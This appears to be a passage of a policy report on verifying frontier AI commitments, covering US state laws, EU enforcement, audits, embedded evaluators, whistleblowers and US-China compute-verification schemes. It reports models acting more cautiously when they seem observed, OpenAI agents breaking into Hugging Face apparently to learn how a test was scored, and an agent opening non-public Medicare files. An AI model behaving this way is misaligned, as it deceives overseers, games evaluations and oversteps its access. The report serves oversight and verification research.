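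Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, unless it chooses another "reasonable schedule". The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will report on safety incidents every year, but only in combined form and without identifying the companies.

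The law also allows companies to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the full versions for five years. In 2032, a company could legally delete its 2027 evidence about a commitment that runs until 2046, unless the commitment requires the company to keep it longer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by fees on developers, will enforce it (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the only one of the three laws to require outside audits.

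The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, and if these do not settle whether a company is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

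| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key date | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Confidential reports on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | As in New York | Documents on request |
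| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | As in New York | Without undue delay |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | Yes, through a separate directive |

In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. For other incidents, when the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A company in California could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its own inquiry was over. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's reporting rules, leaves less room for that argument, because the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident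 has occurred.

### Trust but verify

The thinking behind the state laws comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains how this is meant to work. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so legislators trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The evidence should help legislators write better rules later, when they know more about the risks.

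So far California relies much more on trusting companies than on checking them. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and may pass them on, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. The attorney general can sue a company for a false statement about its safety practices, but first needs evidence that the statement was false. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited, and questions whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

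Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support the law but say that California needs more capable evaluators, must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and has no answer yet to AI that might fully automate AI research. They add that officials still have to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. A vague framework would be as hard to check as the White House Accord.

The careers of the report's contributors show how small this field is. One has since joined Anthropic, another works for California's emergency office, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its advice wrong, but the same few people may end up designing the checks, carrying them out and working for the companies being checked.

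### Testing a finished model

An outside test produces evidence that the company did not produce itself. It can show that a model is dangerous, but a reassuring result is weaker evidence, because the evaluators may have tested for the wrong things or the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes some evidence for the latter problem. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect.

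Experts disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample what models do when they do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples do not help evaluators anticipate new problems. A monitor could reasonably run tests and also use samples to check whether the results hold in normal use.

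The evaluator may also be unable to publish everything it finds. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes an existing contract under which evaluators cannot publish confidential information without the AI company's consent. Even a complete report on a finished model would not show how the company had used the model in the months before the test.

### Yearly audits from 2028

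An auditor examines how a company works rather than a single model. Illinois will require audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The audits will cover compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the full text of documents that the company published with redactions. The company can require the auditor to read this material on company premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish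 a summary and a redacted copy. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

This is far more specific than the White House Accord, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The bill also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, so an auditor with a single large customer could be formally independent and still afraid to lose the contract. Because the audit tests whether the company obeys the law and its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

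There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Avani Desai (2026), in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both claim an independent assessment even if one assessment was much stricter than the other. An auditor might review controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave out a major risk. She recommends minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would probably profit from such rules, but her point about firms auditing their own designs is sound.

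It will be hard to find enough qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. Desai adds that people who understand models often lack auditing experience, and that experienced auditors often don't understand models. California's drafters chose 2030 for their audits to give the auditing industry time to grow, but Illinois's audits begin in 2028. If skilled auditors are still scarce then, the early audits may mostly confirm that the paperwork is in order.

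### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit may come too late to influence a model that the company trains and releases between audits. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outside assessor with the kind of ongoing access an employee has.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using such evaluators to confirm that companies were slowing down. He promised them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

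Both companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted content.

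With this kind of access, evaluators can answer questions that outsiders cannot. As described earlier, METR concluded that faster growth in training computation had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Reaching that conclusion from public data would have been very difficult. But if a new model design were the cause, evaluators without access to the architecture could struggle to confirm it.

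Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Faculty's independence is open to question because it belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Accenture therefore does not meet the standard that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, which argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

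OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will assess four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls;
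- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- no model has attempted it during internal use; and
- OpenAI would be able to detect a model's reasoning about it.

These claims are much more specific than anything in the accord, and Apollo can test them against OpenAI's training data and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rules on interviews are more restrictive. Apollo may publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, which is better than silence, but readers would not learn what the employee had said. Chiodo considers access to people more valuable than access to documents, because an auditor with a million documents may get no further than one with none.

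Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, whereas OpenAI gives each evaluator the access a particular assessment needs. Mowshowitz seems right about this first phase, though it may still lead to broader access. OpenAI presents it as meeting its commitment under the accord, which asked for less than Altman had pledged.

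Six people may be too few to check a company, even with generous access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts them with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They may also grow too friendly with their hosts, a danger that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, calls "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bank examiners rotate, and a long-term commitment could require AI evaluators to do the same and their team to grow with the company.

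But rotation needs a supply of replacements. To protect their secrets, the companies have discussed preventing anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would make the shortage worse.

Chinese regulators have a legal right to inspect training data and algorithms, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, but the rules apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public, and give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development. They probably would not cover a model that a company used only internally. METR can see such models at Anthropic, but no American law requires Anthropic to continue that access. Verifying a promise meant to last 20 years requires early access that is guaranteed by law.

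### Whistleblowers

Every other check on this list depends partly on what the company chooses to record or show. An employee can reveal that a record is false or that managers have hidden a project from the evaluators.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Illinois requires such a channel too, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an improvement on California's law. The law firm also notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

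If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection would not cover an engineer who runs the computers but has no safety duties, though that engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI suggests that this could matter. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees think that talking to them is dangerous, and one of the two wrote that former colleagues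 were now afraid to speak. A company that promises embedded evaluators could solve much of this problem by stating in writing that any employee may speak to them without permission.

### An inquiry after the Hugging Face breach

Outsiders can also investigate after something goes wrong. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

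METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the attack. METR published its findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face could not have established that motive from its own systems, because doing so requires the agents' records. METR's proposed method for such inquiries also includes interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. Such an inquiry can help show whether an incident was a one-off or part of a wider problem, which is more useful than a count of incidents for somebody checking a promise to control AI agents.

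The inquiry was quick: a public report came out 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. But it depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because METR had no legal right to the records and could not have opened an inquiry on its own.

### The Medicare files

News of another incident took much longer to reach the people affected. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

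The table shows when different rules would have required a report. It gives the earliest and latest possible dates because the exact day in August matters.

| Rule | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| California: 15 days from discovery | 16 August | 15 September |
| New York and Illinois: 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| Illustration: review records within 7 days, then report within 72 hours | 28 June | 28 June |
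| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 10 September |

The 72-hour rule would have brought the report forward by 7 to 37 days. California's rule might not have helped, since OpenAI could have met it and still reported five days later than it did.

Neither deadline would have applied. The New York and Illinois rules were not yet in force. In California, an incident counts only if it involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On the known facts, opening confidential files meets none of these conditions. Illinois copied California's definition. Reports under these laws also go to American officials, who have no duty to pass them to a foreign government. The EU's definition is wider because it includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A similar breach of European health records might count,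 but a breach of Australian files probably would not.

Faster reporting would also have left most of the delay untouched. Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look sooner. Only a duty to search would have dealt with that part of the delay. A commitment could include one in words like these, which no company has adopted:

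> The company will review the activity records of every AI agent that can reach outside systems, no later than 7 days after the activity. If an agent has entered another organisation's system without permission, the company will tell that organisation and a named public office within 72 hours, even if no one was harmed.

The review might still miss an intrusion, especially if another AI system does most of the reading. Companies would also have to report many harmless cases. But an auditor could check fairly easily whether the reviews took place, by picking agents at random and comparing the dates of their activity with the dates of review. If a company wrote the rule into its published framework, California could already penalise it for failing to carry out the reviews.

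## Checking commitments between rival states

California can sue a company that breaks its own safety framework, but no court can make the United States or China open a data centre to the other. If the two countries agreed to limit frontier AI, each would have to check for itself that the other was complying, and each would suspect the other of cheating.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require the coalition to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned both. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model.

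### From declaration to inspection

Each state would begin by declaring its AI chips and the sites that hold them. Under the treaty, any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent utilisation, they would reach 10²² FLOP in nine days but need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴. A cheater could try to link many small groups over the internet. Fifty groups could in theory finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, although slow connections would lengthen it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such scattered collections among the things a verification system has to rule out.

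A dishonest state would leave its secret sites off the list. Intelligence and police agencies would therefore look for undeclared chips, using the outside evidence described earlier and tips from whistleblowers.

At the declared sites, inspectors would compare serial numbers with the declaration and seal the servers so nobody could open them without leaving a mark. Cankaya (2026) warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper published in June, that seals alone would not stop a capable state. The paper proposes adding cameras, sensors or guards, along with continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which machines they touch.

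A count of existing chips would soon be out of date if new chips went to unmonitored sites. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each one when it leaves the factory and again when it reaches a monitored site. There is a precedent in the first START nuclear treaty, under which American inspectors stationed at the Russian missile factory in Votkinsk checked what left the plant. Some people would track only new chips, because these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

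Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. The treaty lets countries keep using existing models, so inspectors must first distinguish that use, called inference, from training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer learns almost nothing about its computations without special tools.

Cankaya proposes network taps, devices on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. A tap converts the passing data into hashes, which are short codes that change if the data change. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hashes alone. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the operator later substitutes a more innocent version of the data, its hash will not match. The taps must cover every cable that carries information in or out, as they do in the design in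 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed-off set of computers inside the data centre. The set includes at least three systems: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspecting state trusts and one from a third party. Each system repeats the declared work. If a chatbot's answer came from the declared model, all of them should reproduce it. The only information that leaves the sealed-off computers is whether the check passed.

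A re-run can give a slightly different answer even when no one has cheated, because chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the details that affect rounding, such as the software version and how many requests the chip was handling at once.

If two parties have carried out the same training run and disagree about the result, they can use the method in *Verde* (2025) to settle the dispute without the expense of repeating the whole run. They first find the training step at which their records diverge, and then the single operation within that step where the divergence begins. A referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

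If doubts remain, somebody has to investigate on site. The treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which one side names a place and the other has to open it. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly revealing steps that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

The treaty's ban on research would be harder to verify, because chip checks would not catch someone who works out a much better training method on paper. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so officials could interview them. Training runs between the two thresholds would be limited to approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

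### What states could use now

Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. They believe that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a record of what it runs | A state may not trust the chip's maker; old chips may need replacing | Needs research |
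| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and look for undeclared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did, for comparison with the declared total | The analysis needs separate computers that both sides can secure | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Usable now |
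| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Usable now |

The methods that are ready now don't guarantee any particular chance of success. An informant might reveal a secret project in its first month or never. The technical layers could give more exact results, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until research progresses substantially.

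The 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford initiative and its partners, sounds more hopeful, even though its assumptions about technology and politics are deliberately pessimistic. It finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. Rules on AI in data centres appear verifiable within a few years if states make a serious effort. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' caution, since both expect the work to take money and time that no government has yet committed.

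Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips already on sale, lets an operator make believable claims about some computations without revealing the data. The Oxford initiative considers it good enough for less sensitive work at a limited scale, but says data centres would need serious investment in security for the most sensitive work.

Cankaya's system is designed for data centres that already exist. The goal is for it to take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. In principle, engineers could build it from parts that anyone can buy, but nobody has yet built one important part, a filter hardwired into a chip that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft for experts to criticise. The system suits inference better than training, because a few hundred chips can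 serve a model as a closed group with modest traffic in and out, whereas a large training run sends enormous amounts of data between far more chips. The training runs that the treaty bans would therefore be harder to monitor in detail than inference.

Experts disagree about how much verification should rely on the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Cankaya would give them low priority, because arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. That record is a good reason to start with taps and repeated calculations, which let each side rely on its own equipment. Cankaya also doubts that a total FLOP count is enough to catch secret AI development, although the MIRI treaty expresses its limits in FLOP. The two proposals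 are compatible if inspectors check the total against detailed records of the computing work.

Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026. It distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic methods under proof, and network taps under infrastructure. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, and that public authorities and companies have to be involved. The paper does not bind either government, but it gives researchers in both countries a common starting point.

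### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can't examine every chip, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose a state has declared N chips and d of them are no longer at their declared sites. Inspectors pick n serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is about

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^d

If inspectors check n of N chips at random, each missing chip has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. If d chips are missing, the chance of finding at least one is therefore about 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵈ. With 100,000 chips, 500 of them missing, and 600 checks, that is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

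The next table shows how the number of checks depends on how many of the 100,000 chips are missing. It also shows how long the missing chips would take to do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming they are H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

| Missing chips | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 | 3 days |
| 500 | 600 | 29 days |
| 50 | 5,800 | 9.5 months |
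| 16 | 17,100 | 2.5 years |

Large thefts are easy to find, but they become dangerous quickly. With 500 missing chips, a state could complete a banned run in a month, so a yearly count might come eleven months too late. The sample also has to grow with the total number of chips, because otherwise each missing chip is less likely to be in it. If a state has a million chips and 500 are missing, inspectors need about 6,000 checks. Sampling declared chips also can't reveal a warehouse that the state never declared.

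Inspectors can also check computing records by re-running a random sample of them. If a share p of the records is false, n re-runs have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching at least one. When one record in a thousand is false, about 2,300 re-runs give a 90 percent chance. Cankaya points out that the number of re-runs needed does not rise with the amount of computing inspected, which keeps the cost down.

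But if each false record hides an average amount of work, a site with 100,000 H100s could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months by falsifying only one record in a thousand. A treaty should therefore set the tolerated amount of hidden work in FLOP and use it to calculate the number of re-runs for each site.

Sampling could also make some slow cryptographic methods practical. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its data, so the inspecting state would no longer need its own computers in the data centre. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 2,300 proofs would take one chip about three weeks, or 21 chips about a day. But frontier models are much larger, and these proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding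 of AI chips.

### Ten years of checks and false alarms

If each yearly round of checks independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a secret project, the chance that ten rounds all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Inspectors therefore have about a 97 percent chance of finding it within ten years.

But the rounds of inspection may not be independent. If the project is in a military bunker that inspectors aren't allowed to enter, they will miss it every year for the same reason. In the extreme case, the 30 percent is the chance that the cheater picked a method the inspectors can detect. If the inspectors miss the project in the first year, they will miss it every year, so the chance of detection after ten years is still about 30 percent.

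Real systems probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the project sits in a permanent blind spot, and that if it doesn't, yearly checks have a 43 percent chance of finding it each year. The overall chance of finding it in the first year is again 30 percent, but the chance of finding it within ten years is only about 70 percent, and more rounds of the same checks would barely raise that.

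Varying the checks is therefore better than repeating them. Inspectors could interview staff one year and recount chips the next, or combine several of Baker and colleagues' layers. They could also re-examine old evidence. In Cankaya's system the hashes can stay in storage, so inspectors could use better software in 2036 to check work from 2027, and a cheater would have to guess in advance what that software could find.

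Repeated checks help only if there is still time to act on them. A secret project that runs for ten years faces ten rounds of checks, but a state that takes 500 chips and trains a model in a month may finish before the first one. Cankaya argues that cheating is deterred when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If the chance is 30 percent, the penalty has to be more than 3.3 times the gain. A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others may think no penalty is large enough.

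More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of 200 honest sites has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per year, there will be about two a year, or 20 in ten years. Suppose one site is cheating and the checks have a 30 percent chance of catching it each year. On average, that adds 0.3 real alarms a year to about two false ones, so about one alarm in eight is real.

Cankaya warns that a government that treats every technical fault as a violation will soon destroy the agreement, but that if both governments get used to dismissing alarms as faults, a cheater can pass off violations as faults too. A second check with its own 1 percent error rate would reduce the 20 false alarms to 0.2, provided its errors are independent of the first check's. If the same software misjudges the same harmless work twice, the second check adds nothing. Before the treaty takes effect, the two sides should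 therefore test the system on work they both know to be legal.

### Inspections in earlier treaties

Nuclear treaties gave the United States and Russia detailed rights to inspect each other. Under New START, which was in force from 2011 until February 2026, each could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at other sites. Each missile had its own identification number, and inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, gives its members no comparable rights.

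| | New START | Biological Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Data on forces twice a year, and notices of changes | Yearly returns, which many members do not file | AI chips and their sites |
| Inspections | Up to 18 a year by each side | None | Continuous access to monitored chips at first, plus challenge inspections |
| If one side suspects a breach | A joint commission discusses it | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | Investigation, then pressure such as sanctions |

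Because the biological convention had no inspections, the Soviet Union was able to join it and then run a very large secret weapons programme. Western governments suspected this, but Russia did not admit it until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin. Members later negotiated an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. Companies and governments are likely to raise both objections to AI inspections.

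Just as the same biology laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, the same AI chips can answer customers' questions or train a banned model. Occasional visits are useful at a missile base because it changes slowly, but an operator can switch chips to another task at once. Infrequent visits would also be a problem. With 18 random inspections a year across 200 sites, a particular site has a 9 percent chance of a visit in any year and a 61 percent chance of at least one over ten years. Inspectors who did visit might not recognise what they saw.

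A right to inspect also does not guarantee that inspections will happen. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so neither side visited the other's bases for nearly six years. Network taps could keep recording during such a break, although they would still need guarding.

### Three objections

Inspections could leak secrets, because a data centre holds customers' data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a rival state would like to copy both. According to an article in Lawfare, one side can run an agreed program on its own private data and prove the result without showing the data. Dong makes a similar case for cryptographic evidence in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing. This is a good answer in principle, but the equipment could still leak. A rigged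 device could send its owner one bit of information with each deliberate fault, so Cankaya would limit the number of faults allowed. Each additional facility would also add another place where secrets could leak.

The second objection is that the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but they think the risk of human extinction matters more. Verification would partly solve this problem, since each side could hold back without relying on the other's word. It would not persuade somebody who thinks the lead itself keeps America safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes roughly this view. He called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,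 Bessent says*. The draft treaty also lets countries keep their chips, so a state that left could restart quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, which could delay such a state by a decade or more, but decided against it to preserve the safe uses of AI.

The third objection is that the tools are immature, and the critics are largely right. One open problem is that an operator might send results past the network taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is easier for defenders to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second than to stop them altogether. At 1,000 bits per second, a 100-gigabyte model file would take about 25 years to leak. But the same leak could carry about 20 words of text a second, which might still be useful for running a secret chatbot.

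Scher and colleagues reply that countries can start with easier measures to build confidence and add stricter ones later. They also argue that waiting makes verification harder, because there will be more chips in more places. The case for research is strong even if no treaty follows, because governments would otherwise have to invent the tools during a crisis. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using US talks with China to prepare verification measures.

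### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Those talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that China had announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States had issued no similar statement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September.

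During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he and Donald Trump agreed to continue their countries' dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two sides will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and will set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging test methods would be useful, but neither country would have to show that it applies them.

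Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, reached an understanding on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The content of the understanding therefore depends on whose account one uses.

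| Account | What the two leaders agreed or discussed |
|---|---|
| Bessent, first version | Humans take part in any military decision that AI makes |
| Bessent, second version | No major military operation starts without a human |
| Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff | Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control |

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets the American and Chinese accounts side by side. If a drone's software chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself, that would break the American version but perhaps not the Chinese one, because one attack may not be a "major operation". The Chinese wording is broad enough to fit almost any policy.

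Even a precisely worded agreement would be difficult to verify. A satellite cannot show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation before approving it. Records of who approved what could help, but armed forces are unlikely to show them to a rival. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

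On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

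The incident channel would be the easiest of these promises to monitor. Each side could send a test alert on the first Monday of every month, and the other could reply within an hour. Each year, both could publish the test dates and the number of real alerts, without revealing what the alerts contained. This would show that the channel works, but it would not show that either side reports every incident. Trump and Xi could agree to it in December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

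## Judging whether a commitment was kept

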